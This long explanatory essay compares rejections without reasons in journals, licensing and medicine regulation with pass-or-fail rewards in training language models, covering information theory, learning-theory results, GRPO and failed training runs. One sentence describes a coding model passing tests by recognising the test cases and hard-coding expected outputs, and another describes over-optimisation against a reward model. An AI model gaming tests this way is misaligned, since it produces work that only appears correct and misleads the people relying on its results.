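# Learning from rejections that give no reasons: researchers, regulators and AI systems

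## What is a rejection without reasons?

A rejection without reasons turns down a piece of work, an application or an attempt without explaining why. Authors, grant applicants, companies that need a licence, lower courts whose rulings a higher court overturns, and AI models in training all get them. The evaluator is whoever makes the decision, and may be a reviewer, a funder, a regulator, a court or a piece of software. A bare verdict is a decision to accept or reject that comes without reasons.

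An author sends a paper to a journal and gets back a form letter saying that the editors regret they cannot publish it. The editors may have objected to the topic, the method or the writing, and the author can't tell which.

A company in India asked the government to renew the licence of its news channel, MediaOne. In January 2022 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting refused, saying the Home Ministry had denied the channel security clearance. The order gave no reason for the denial, although the company had already complained that nobody had told it the grounds.

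A language model in training writes a program to solve a coding exercise. Test software runs the program, a test fails, and the attempt scores 0. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that divides by zero on line 73. That program would score 0, and so would a page of nonsense.

Often the evaluator has reasons but withholds them. India's Home Ministry showed its file on MediaOne to the High Court of Kerala in a sealed cover, and the court twice ruled against the company, relying on papers the company had never seen. The Supreme Court set the refusal aside in April 2023 in *Madhyamam Broadcasting Limited Versus Union of India & Ors* (Chandrachud, 2023). Similarly, Hübotter and colleagues point out that many coding environments produce error messages that the usual training methods ignore.

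### Kinds of feedback, in order of content

Several kinds of feedback fall between a bare verdict and a complete answer. The examples in the table are invented, except for line 73.

| Feedback | What an author might get | What a coding model might get |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "We cannot accept your paper" | Fail |
| Score | 4 out of 10 | 7 of 12 tests passed |
| Location of the error | The trouble is in the second experiment | The crash comes on line 73 |
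| Suggested correction | Add a control group to the second experiment | Check that the total is not zero before dividing |
| Demonstration | A full version of the paper that the journal would take | A complete working program |

A critique is feedback in words that points out an error, suggests a correction, or does both. A demonstration shows a complete correct answer.

The order follows a formal one in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), where Xu, Nie and colleagues consider a learner who must find a hidden chain of reasoning steps. They compare four replies to a wrong attempt: that it is wrong, which step went wrong first, what that step should have been, and the whole correct chain. By their measure, the problem gets much easier with each more informative reply.

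A score without comments is close to a bare verdict. In machine learning, a pass or fail is a score with two possible values. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of research on teaching, classes both "right or wrong" and "percentage correct" as verification. From a 4 out of 10, an author can estimate roughly how far a submission is from acceptance, but not which changes would bring it closer.

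An evaluator can always reduce a critique to a number, but nobody can recover the critique from the number. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, orders the methods by how much of the critique they keep, from those that keep all of it to those that reduce it to a single number.

The source of feedback does not determine how much detail it contains. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) distinguishes four conditions for a model that keeps revising its answers: no feedback, a correct-or-incorrect signal, the output from running the code, and comments from another model acting as judge. Neither of the last two guarantees a critique, since the output from running code may be a full error log or just a list of passed and failed tests, and a judge model may write a paragraph or return only a number.

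A form letter can run to three polite paragraphs and still give only the verdict. The MediaOne order did name a ground, but the ground was another ministry's unexplained refusal, so the company learned little from it. In Xu and colleagues' formal account, the measure of difficulty goes to infinity if the feedback is random text. Their guarantees also require that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback does not, on average, favour a false account of the task over the true one. The table therefore covers only feedback that is accurate and understandable. It leaves out confident but mistaken critiques, which may well do more harm than a form letter.

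More detailed feedback does not reliably help people learn more. Shute describes a 1985 experiment in which Kulhavy and colleagues had undergraduates read a 2,400-word passage and answer 16 multiple-choice questions. Some students then saw only the correct answers. Others saw progressively more, up to an explanation of why the wrong answer was wrong and a pointer to the relevant lines. The students who saw only the correct answers learned the most and the fastest. A 1976 study by Hanna found that able students scored highest when told only whether their answers were right, while weaker students scored highest with elaborated feedback. Across two large meta-analyses, about a third of the studies found that feedback made learning worse.

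These were mostly short exercises with one-line answers. "The answer is B" is quick to read and leaves nothing to work out, which is why Shute puts the bare correct answer near the simple end of a list of feedback types ordered by complexity, while Xu and colleagues put the full demonstration at the rich end. A rejected paper has no equivalent short correct answer. So although the classroom results give good reason to doubt that longer feedback is always better, they are weak evidence that a form letter serves an author well.

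### Content, coverage and audience

People who complain that an evaluator is "silent" may mean that each decision has little content, that many cases never get a decision (a problem of coverage), or that reasons exist but the wrong people see them (a problem of audience).

The content of feedback and its coverage can vary independently. One office might write five careful pages to a tenth of its applicants and never answer the rest, while another sends everyone a single line. Silence can also convey a verdict to anyone who has worked out the rule behind it. In a 1992 experiment that Shute describes, Schroth told some learners "incorrect" after each mistake and nothing after a right answer, and told others "correct" after a right answer and nothing after a mistake. But applicants can't infer a verdict from silence when an office is merely behind with its post.

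A sparse reward is a training signal that comes only at the end of an attempt and is usually zero, so most of the model's individual steps get no feedback of their own. One-sided feedback means that an evaluator learns the outcomes only of what it accepts. A funder, for example, sees what its funded projects produce but never what the rejected ones would have produced. Such an evaluator can repeat the same mistake for years without any sign of it.

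Whether a rejection comes with reasons can depend on who is reading it, which is easiest to see in the regulation of medicines. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides that it cannot approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which sets out the deficiencies and may recommend ways to address them. For decades the agency treated these letters as confidential, so only the applicant received this critique. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of them, all for drugs it had since approved. It later released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

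The agency has not kept that promise consistently. It paused the releases in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer, and resumed them in July, according to *An Incomplete Response* (Life Science Leader, October 2026) by Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looks like another pause. The dispute is only about publishing the letters, which applicants receive either way.

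Outsiders cannot rely on the applicants for the reasons, either. FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the press releases the companies issued afterward. Life Science Leader reports that the releases reflected 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, about 14 percent, so a rival firm hoping to avoid the same mistakes would have learned very little from them.

MediaOne's case had a stranger audience. The reasons were in writing, and the only people outside the government who read them were judges.

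### How journals, funders and agencies decide

At a journal or conference, an editor or chair looks at each submission first and may reject it before full peer review. This is called a desk rejection, and it often comes as a form letter. Otherwise, the paper goes to reviewers, typically two or more researchers in the field, who write reports and often give scores. The editor or chair then makes a decision and usually sends the reports to the author. The same journal can therefore reject one paper without giving reasons and another with several pages of critique.

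Grant decisions also depend on a budget. Reviewers score the proposals, a panel discusses and ranks them, and the funder funds them in rank order until the money runs out. A proposal can be rejected because others ranked higher, even if nothing in particular is wrong with it. The funder could then honestly tell the applicant that the money ran out just above their proposal, but that would give them nothing to fix.

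Officials check an application against a set of conditions. Before refusing an application, some agencies warn the applicant and invite a reply, as the Indian ministry did with MediaOne. After a refusal, the applicant may be able to appeal or go to court.

*5 U.S.C. § 555* (OpenJurist) requires a United States federal agency that denies a written request made in connection with one of its proceedings to give prompt notice and "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may omit the statement when it is affirming an earlier denial or when the denial is self-explanatory. That brief statement may be the only explanation many applicants get. *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, notes that in a vast number of federal cases no law requires the agency to hold an evidentiary hearing.

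Reasons serve somewhat different purposes in law than they do for a learner. Chandrachud lists five purposes of a reasoned order: holding officials to account, letting a court review the decision, making the decision itself more careful, making the institution look fair, and serving open government. The list doesn't include helping the applicant do better next time, and a statement of grounds that satisfies a judge can still be poor advice for the applicant.

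### How a language model learns from a reward

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one according to probabilities. The model is called a policy when it is viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's probabilities by trial and error.

Developers give the model a task, and the model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout. The rollout receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and the choices in low-scoring ones less likely. A common method has the model try the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If one of four attempts scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

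The method that Hübotter and colleagues use as their baseline applies that figure equally to every token in the attempt. It therefore marks down every line of the program that divides by zero on line 73, including the good ones. Working out which part of an attempt caused its success or failure is called credit assignment, and a bare verdict helps very little with it.

Unlike an author who reads a rejection letter and thinks about it, a model in ordinary reinforcement learning never sees its reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the model. A critique can work differently, because developers can show it to the model and have the model try again.

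For code and mathematics, the reward can come from an automatic check. Helpfulness and good writing have no such check, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, often a choice of the better of two answers. Because people are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements and score the rollouts. The reward model only approximates the real evaluator, so with enough training against it, the scores can keep rising while quality by the evaluator's standard falls. This is called over-optimisation.

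### What it means to improve

"Learning from a rejection" can mean passing next time, producing better work, or understanding the evaluator's rule. These do not always go together.

The MediaOne case shows how much what passes can differ from what is good. When the Supreme Court examined the file, it found that the reasons for the refusal were the channel's supposed "anti-establishment" stance and its shareholders' alleged links to the organisation Jamaat-e-Islami Hind. The court held that neither was a legitimate purpose for the refusal and that nothing in the file established the links. If the ministry had disclosed these reasons in 2022, the company would have understood the rule and could perhaps have passed by criticising the government less, but its journalism would have been worse. A coding model can similarly pass its tests by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns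 the expected outputs without solving the problem.

A learner can also pass without understanding why. Xu and colleagues propose a learning algorithm that keeps a set of hypotheses about the task and discards those that conflict with the feedback. It stops exploring once all the remaining hypotheses lead to the same action, even if they differ in every other way. Similarly, an author whose accepted papers were all short and came with public data can keep submitting such papers for a whole career without learning which feature the editors cared about.

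Whether feedback appears to improve work also depends on which task is tested and when. Shute cites an experiment by Phye and Sanders (1994) on verbal analogies. Students who received the correct answers did clearly better on a retention test than students who received general advice, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a task that required them to transfer the skill. Schmidt and colleagues (1989) gave people practising a simple timing task their results after every trial, or only after sets of 5, 10 or 15 trials. The longer the set, the worse people did during practice and the better they did on a later test.

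Language models have a version of this too. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt a task, read a critique and try again. Standard training on the whole exchange improved the second attempts but did little for the first. The model had become better at using a critique, which doesn't help a user who wants a good answer straight away. Similarly, an author can make a paper much stronger in revision and then repeat all the old faults in the next one.

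Each meaning of "improve" needs its own test. Acceptance on resubmission measures only whether the work passes. Someone other than the original evaluator has to judge whether the work got better. To test whether the learner understands the rule, the learner has to predict the verdict on cases the evaluator has not yet decided.

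## How much can be learned from yes-or-no answers alone?

Information theory measures the content of an answer in bits. One bit is what a learner gets from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A bare verdict carries one bit on average at the very most, and much less when the learner could have guessed it. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average information in a verdict, which information theorists call its entropy, is

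H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The formula averages the information from the two possible answers, weighting each by how often it occurs. If p is the probability of acceptance, an acceptance carries −log₂ p bits and a rejection carries −log₂ (1 − p) bits, so the less likely answer carries more information.

| Chance of acceptance | Bits in a "yes" | Bits in a "no" | Average per verdict |
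|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

An author who submits to a journal that accepts one paper in eight gets about half a bit of information per decision on average, but only a fifth of a bit from a rejection. At an acceptance rate of 1 percent, twelve decisions together provide on average about as much information as one toss of a fair coin. Here p is the learner's own estimate of the chance of acceptance. An author who knows nothing else can use the journal's acceptance rate, but one who is already certain that the paper will be rejected learns nothing from the rejection.

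A yes-or-no answer gives the most information on average when both answers are equally likely (p = 0.5). In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to train language models on tasks that the models pass about half the time.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares a yes-or-no verdict with being told the right answer. The right answer carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the chance that the learner would have given it, so it teaches the worst learners the most, while a verdict teaches them almost nothing. Patel adds that raising the pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, a learner that starts from nothing spends most of its training at pass rates where verdicts carry very little information.

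### A four-digit code

Suppose a lock opens to a four-digit code, all 10,000 codes are equally likely, and the learner can try as often as they like. Finding the code takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information.

If a lock has 10,000 possible codes and only opens or stays shut, a learner may have to try them all, and will need about 5,000 tries on average. The first failure rules out one code and leaves 9,999, which provides about 0.00014 bits of information.

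If the lock also shows which digit is the first wrong one, the learner can find the digits in order. Each digit takes at most nine wrong tries, so the learner needs at most 37 tries (36 failures and then the right code) and 19 on average. The first reply from this lock carries about 0.52 bits on average, roughly 350 times as much as the first reply from the plain lock.

If the lock also shows what the first wrong digit should have been, the learner learns at least one digit from each failure and needs at most five tries. If it shows the whole code after the first failure, the learner needs only two tries.

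A different learner gets only yes-or-no answers but still does well, because it may ask any question. Asking "Is the code below 5000?" halves the possibilities, and a similar question halves those that remain. Fourteen such questions are always enough to find one code among 10,000, because they can separate 16,384 codes, while thirteen can separate only 8,192. Each answer carries at most one bit, the same limit as a verdict from the plain lock.

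The plain lock shows only whether a code is exactly right. The result is nearly always no, so a failed attempt reveals little. An author is in much the same position when a journal will rule only on complete papers. Asking whether the journal would consider a topic at all might split the possibilities fairly evenly, but asking whether it will publish a particular forty-page paper often doesn't.

Prior knowledge can make each verdict more informative. A learner who knows that the owner chose a year between 1950 and 2009 as the code has only 60 codes to try, so the first failure rules out one-sixtieth of the possibilities.

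A score can also help, more than its size suggests. If a four-digit lock shows how many digits are right, but not which, the learner can start at 0000, change one digit at a time and watch the count. It rises when the new digit is right and falls when the old one was, and this method never needs more than 34 tries. But it works only if the learner can retry without penalty and the score changes only when the work does. Neither is usually true for an author who resubmits a paper with one paragraph changed to see whether a 4 becomes a 5.

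The lock is also unrealistic because it gives no clues besides whether it opens. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who learned a great deal from their last company and is starting another. Very little of that knowledge came from the single bit of whether the last company succeeded. Entropy limits only what a learner can get from the verdict, not what they can pick up while doing the work.

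### The general result

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of the code example. Their learner picks an action from a finite list and receives feedback in words, but never sees the reward the action earns. The learner has a set of hypotheses about the task, each of which specifies how good every action is and what feedback that action would receive. For the lock, each possible code is a hypothesis.

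The learner also needs a way to check hypotheses against feedback, which Xu and colleagues call a hypothesis verifier. It takes an action, the feedback on that action and one hypothesis, and returns zero if the three are consistent or a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. A hypothesis that scores zero may still be false. Suppose the learner tries 4711 and hears that the second digit is the first wrong one. The verifier then penalises every code that does not begin with 4 and every code that begins with 47. This leaves 900 possible codes, compared with 9,999 after a bare "wrong".

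Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which every attempt could still surprise the learner. An attempt could do so if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all earlier attempts, within a small tolerance, but disagree by more than that tolerance about its reward. The older eluder dimension uses rewards for both the evidence and the disagreement. The newer measure is called "transfer" because the learner can use feedback in words to draw conclusions about reward.

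Xu and colleagues calculate the measure for their hidden chain of reasoning, which has L steps and S options per step, and earns a reward only if every step is correct. The lock is the case where L is 4 and S is 10.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Difficulty, L steps with S options | Most tries for the four-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which step went wrong first | S × L | 37 |
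| What that step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | 1 | 2 |

The middle column gives only the order of growth, while the right-hand column counts the tries, including the one that succeeds. For long tasks, the growth matters most. A fifth digit would multiply the count in the first row by ten, add nine tries to the second and one to the third, and leave the fourth unchanged. With ten digits, the four counts are 10 billion, 91, 11 and 2.

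Locating the error helps the learner most, because the learner can then solve the steps one at a time. Also giving the correct step removes the search within each step, which helps a lot if there are thousands of options and much less if there are ten. At least in a task like this one, a reviewer with only two minutes may do best to say where the problem is, for example "the second experiment is the problem".

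Few tasks are structured exactly like this. A paper has no first wrong step the way a code has a first wrong digit, and fixing the second experiment can break the argument of the third. The table also allows only one correct chain, whereas a journal would accept many different papers, so finding an acceptable one from yes-or-no verdicts alone would take fewer attempts than S^L.

HELiX, Xu and colleagues' algorithm for discarding hypotheses, tries the action that looks best under the remaining hypothesis that predicts the highest reward. They prove that over T attempts, its total shortfall against always choosing the best action grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, apart from a factor for the size of the hypothesis set. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per attempt shrinks toward zero. They also show that learning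 from feedback is never harder than learning from reward, as measured by the transfer eluder dimension, as long as the feedback separates hypotheses at least as well as reward would.

These are all upper limits on difficulty. Xu and colleagues point out that some tasks with an infinite transfer eluder dimension are still trivial, for instance when the evaluator names the best action but the rewards for all the others stay unknown. The lock doesn't require the theorem, since counting the codes gives the exact figures.

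### What the result assumes

Besides feedback that is unbiased and that the learner can interpret, the guarantees need a true hypothesis somewhere in the learner's stock.

A critique is uninformative to a learner who can't interpret it, even if someone else could learn a lot from it. For example, a combination lock that displayed the first wrong position in an unfamiliar script would be no more helpful than one that only opens or stays shut, at least until the learner deciphered the script.

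An evaluator counts as unbiased here even if it misjudges single cases, as long as its errors don't lean in one direction. Suppose a faulty lock always points one place too far to the right. When the first digit is wrong, the learner hears that the second is wrong, concludes that the first is right, and never corrects it. With the plain lock, they would eventually have got in. A small bias does less damage. Xu and colleagues find that if the verifier's average error on the true hypothesis is at most Δ, the guarantee worsens by a term of order √Δ.

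Unbiased feedback should almost never lead the learner to discard the true hypothesis. Xu and colleagues checked this by hand in ten games of Battleship played by a language model, which proposed hypotheses about the hidden ships. The true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at about 96 percent of the steps.

Whether the stock includes the true hypothesis is the hardest of these to check in practice. If the code contains a letter and the learner considers only digits, they can try all 10,000 digit codes on the plain lock without opening it. With the lock that shows the first wrong position, the learner will discover the mistake within 37 tries, because they will have ruled out all ten digits for one position. Similarly, an author who has never considered that a journal might object to the topic could spend years improving the statistics.

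### One verdict for the whole or one for each part

Learning theorists have asked more generally what a learner loses by hearing only "right" or "wrong". In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) consider learners who label items one at a time, choosing from k possible labels. They compare a learner who is told the correct label after each choice with one who is told only whether the choice was right. Hearing only right or wrong multiplies the worst-case expected number of mistakes by at most a constant times k, and for some tasks the increase is that large.

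With two labels, a yes-or-no answer is as informative as the correct label, because a spam filter that learns it was wrong to call a message spam also learns that the message is not spam. With ten labels, the number of tries needed grows by a modest factor. The same rule applies to the lock, where k, the number of possible answers, is 10 for a verdict on one digit and 10,000 for a verdict on the complete code. If the lock gave a separate verdict on every digit, the learner could test all four positions at once and would need at most ten tries.

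Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that judging each step has a smaller advantage over judging only the final result than people assume. They consider a set of past attempts, each recorded with only a total score, which is the sum of hidden scores for the steps. The learner looks for step scores whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then learns from these estimates as though the evaluator had supplied them. Jia and colleagues prove that this needs more data than real step scores would, but only by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

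The proof requires that the past attempts cover the steps a good attempt would take. Coverage is measured by how many times more often the good attempt takes a given step, in a given situation, than the past attempts did. If the lock reports the number of right digits, each digit can be credited separately. Random tries contain any particular right digit one time in ten, so the coverage figure is 10. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the credit belongs to the complete code. Random tries contain that code one time in 10,000, so the coverage figure is 10,000. The theorem still holds in this second case, but it guarantees almost nothing.

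*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder case of a learner who has no such stock and must explore. Its algorithm can learn from totals alone when some spread of attempts would cover everything a sensible learner might do. The number of attempts it needs grows with the coverage figure and with the cube of the number of steps.

They also construct a task that is much harder to learn from totals alone. It has only two steps, the learner knows in advance how each action leads to the next situation, and d unknown numbers determine the rewards. Existing methods need a number of attempts that grows roughly with d² when they get a score after each step, but with only the total, any method needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Even a very short task can therefore be practically impossible to learn from a result at the end, so the length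 of an attempt is a poor guide to how much can be learned from that result alone.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The lock never errs. Reviewers do, and the entropy of a verdict counts their errors as information along with everything else.

Suppose an author thinks it equally likely that a paper is sound or flawed. Suppose also that the journal rejects 75 percent of sound papers, because space is short and reviewers differ, and 95 percent of flawed ones. These figures are invented, but a selective journal could plausibly have something like them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a rejected paper is sound is

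(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.44

The rejection has lowered the author's estimate of the chance that the paper is sound from 50 percent to 44 percent. An acceptance would have raised it to 83 percent. If the paper went to one similar journal after another, and their errors were independent, it would take ten rejections in a row to bring the estimate below 10 percent.

This journal accepts 15 percent of papers overall, so its verdict has an entropy of about 0.61 bits. Only about 0.06 bits of that is information about whether the paper is sound. The other nine tenths reflects limited space and chance. The formula at the start of the section therefore gives an upper limit, and a noisy evaluator's verdicts can provide far less information.

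An author may have more reason to ignore a single unexplained rejection than to act on it. Without a critique, the author can't check whether the journal's objection is mistaken, and rewriting a sound paper because one journal turned it down could easily make it worse.

Noise also makes searching slower. If the lock jams three times in four even when the code is right, a learner who works through the codes in order will on average complete three failed rounds and find the code halfway through the fourth, after about 35,000 tries instead of 5,000. A learner who doesn't suspect the jamming will stop after one failed round and conclude that no code works.

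### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Developers train language models on pass-or-fail rewards with great success, although by these calculations the method should hardly work. A model writes thousands of tokens in an attempt and gets at most one bit of feedback.

For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per yes-or-no answer, that comes to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. They also tried training only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter. The smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters (the numbers that training changes), did as well as the whole model, as they had predicted from the count of bits. Learning from text needs far more room. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model,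 has about 3 bits of storage for every token of its training text.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 school-level word problems while letting only 13 numbers change, a total of 26 bytes. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes through the set, so it received about 90,000 verdicts.

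| Training | Score with 13 parameters | Score with 120 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| Demonstrations | 83% | 84% |
| Pass-or-fail rewards | 91% | 95% |

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how cleanly each kind of data separates what matters from what doesn't. With k attempts at a problem, the rewards hold at most k bits. The attempts run to many pages, but without the rewards they contain nothing about how to do better. Once the rewards are attached, whatever tends to go with success recurs across the successful attempts, and its effect on the model builds up. Wording unrelated to success appears in both successful and failed attempts, so its effects cancel out.

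A demonstration has no such labels. The model can't tell which parts of a worked solution made it correct, so it has to imitate the whole solution, including the phrasing and layout, which is too much to store in thirteen numbers.

A demonstration was the best feedback in the table for the code because only one code is right and every digit matters, so the demonstration contains nothing irrelevant. But a worked solution is one of many that would do, and a learner can't tell from it alone which details matter. An author who receives a paper that the journal liked has the same difficulty, since they can't tell which features won the editors over.

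The experiment also tests storage capacity more than learning speed. Demonstrations did poorly when few parameters could change and worked best when at least a million could. The result doesn't show that a learner with many adjustable parameters should prefer yes-or-no verdicts to demonstrations.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, makes a similar argument without the limit on storage. It argues that reward supplies few bits but all of them concern the goal, while training on text supplies many bits, mostly about predicting words that have little bearing on the task. As evidence, the essay cites models trained to imitate their own successful attempts, which improve less than models trained on rewards even though they see much the same material and get a signal on every token.

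According to the essay, a few well-aimed bits are enough when the model is already close to the goal, but they could not teach it language from scratch. The model in the 13-parameter experiment started with 76 percent of the answers right. At that pass rate, a verdict carries up to 0.8 bits on average, close to the one-bit maximum. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed, and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

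Some of the 15-point gain in the table may come from the way the researchers posed the questions and read the answers. In another set of results in the same paper, taken partly from earlier work, the untrained model scores 88 percent on the same test and the version with 13 trained parameters scores 92. The gain can't all come from the question format and scoring, because the second set also includes harder tests, and the average over six tests rose from 40 to 50 percent. When every parameter could change, the average was 55 percent.

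The experiments covered only mathematics. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance, perhaps because they had already been trained on similar problems. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), who used the same kind of tiny adapter, report that training one directly on rewards often gives poor results because the rewards are sparse. They first train a model with no limit on its parameters, then use it to teach the small one, token by token.

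## How do AI systems learn from pass-or-fail rewards?

The training method described earlier, which compares each attempt's score with the average of its group, is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024.

### One update, step by step

For each task, a training program takes these steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts, often eight.
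2. An automatic check gives each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program pushes every token in the attempt equally, making it more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If rᵢ is the score of attempt i in a group of N, its advantage is

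Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

If one of eight attempts passes, the average reward is 0.125, so the pass gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If seven pass and one fails, the failure gets −0.875 and each pass gets 0.125. The rarer result always gets an advantage further from zero, just as the less likely verdict provides more information.

Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the score an attempt would get. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, explains that the group's average score is a good replacement for this prediction. The average takes almost no computation, and it accounts for difficulty because all eight attempts were at the same task.

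Some versions, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), use the formula unchanged. Others also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns 0.875 into about 2.65 and −0.125 into about −0.38. *Max Out GRPO Signal* points out that with this division, the push from a rare success grows without limit as the pass rate falls toward zero. Most versions cap how far one update can move the model, and many add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

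### When all eight attempts get the same score

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is again 0. Either way, the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

p^N + (1 − p)^N

| Chance that an attempt passes | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
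|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

A group of 64 takes as many attempts as eight groups of 8 and on average contains no more passes, even though larger groups look much better in the table. Choosing suitable tasks takes less computation than using larger groups. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when the pass rate is between 20 and 80 percent, at least 83.2 percent of groups of eight give a signal.

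GRPO gets even less from failure than information theory allows. Someone trying codes on a lock can rule out each code that fails, but when all eight attempts in a group fail, GRPO rules out nothing. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines one such group, in which a model could run code while solving a problem. Four attempts reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth reached it after one failed try at running code. The other three ran code until they reached the limit on turns, and settled on a program with a design mistake. A person reading the eight attempts could have told the model at least two useful things, but GRPO made no change because all eight scored 0.

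If a training set contains nothing but such tasks, only the penalty for drifting still has an effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this with 190 mathematics problems that a model had always passed or always failed in 512 attempts.

Training on other tasks helps a model solve only some of the tasks it has always failed. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found that a small model failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, more than three quarters of the 147 remained unsolved.

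*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's performance. This correlation is weak evidence that all-fail groups limit a model's performance, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

The training signal also disappears as a model improves. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how most groups of attempts drift toward all passes, so that a few failures provide most of the correction. Developers often discard groups with identical scores and draw new ones, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists as an existing remedy. This saves computation if there are enough tasks of middling difficulty, but it excludes the hardest tasks, where every attempt fails.

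A model can still be learning when most of its training steps earn no reward. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, and about 70 percent of the steps had zero reward and no learning signal. Verma had drafted the decision to stop the run before noticing that the average reward was a healthy 0.48 in the mixed steps, where some attempts passed and others failed.

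### A model that did not learn to fix bugs

Verma had less success training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. The training set was about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of reported bugs in public code repositories. The model ran commands in a sealed environment, and each attempt scored 1 if the repository's tests passed at the end and 0 otherwise.

Almost every attempt failed. Within 30 steps, the model's entropy, which here measures how varied its token choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

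Over five more versions, Verma added limits on how quickly the model could narrow its choices, a penalty for drifting, a lower learning rate and partial credit. The fifth version collapsed again after about 20 steps. The sixth stayed stable until step 146, when Verma stopped it because the model still wasn't learning. By then the average reward was about 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16. The highest rewards came from the same tasks as before, and only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test.

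Verma blames six things: successes were too rare, the partial credit rewarded the wrong behaviour, the model was too weak to reason about whole repositories, there were too few tasks, one final score had to cover about ten turns, and nothing checked the work before the end. Verma made this diagnosis after the fact, and the runs don't show how much each cause mattered. Verma also limits the conclusion to this setup, since other teams have trained strong coding agents with larger task sets, more frequent feedback and models specialised in code.

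### Easier tasks first

One remedy is to start with tasks that the model sometimes passes and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) does this for robot control. The untrained model succeeded in about 2 percent of episodes on three sets of tasks and in 0.4 percent on a set of longer ones. Training began with the three easier sets and added harder tasks once the model began to succeed on the easier ones.

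Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the idea on a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. The model gets a list of connections that form a star, with branches running out from the centre, and must find the path to a given endpoint. A small model never solved puzzles with ten branches of ten points each, and training on puzzles of this size alone taught it nothing. When half of the training puzzles had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones too.

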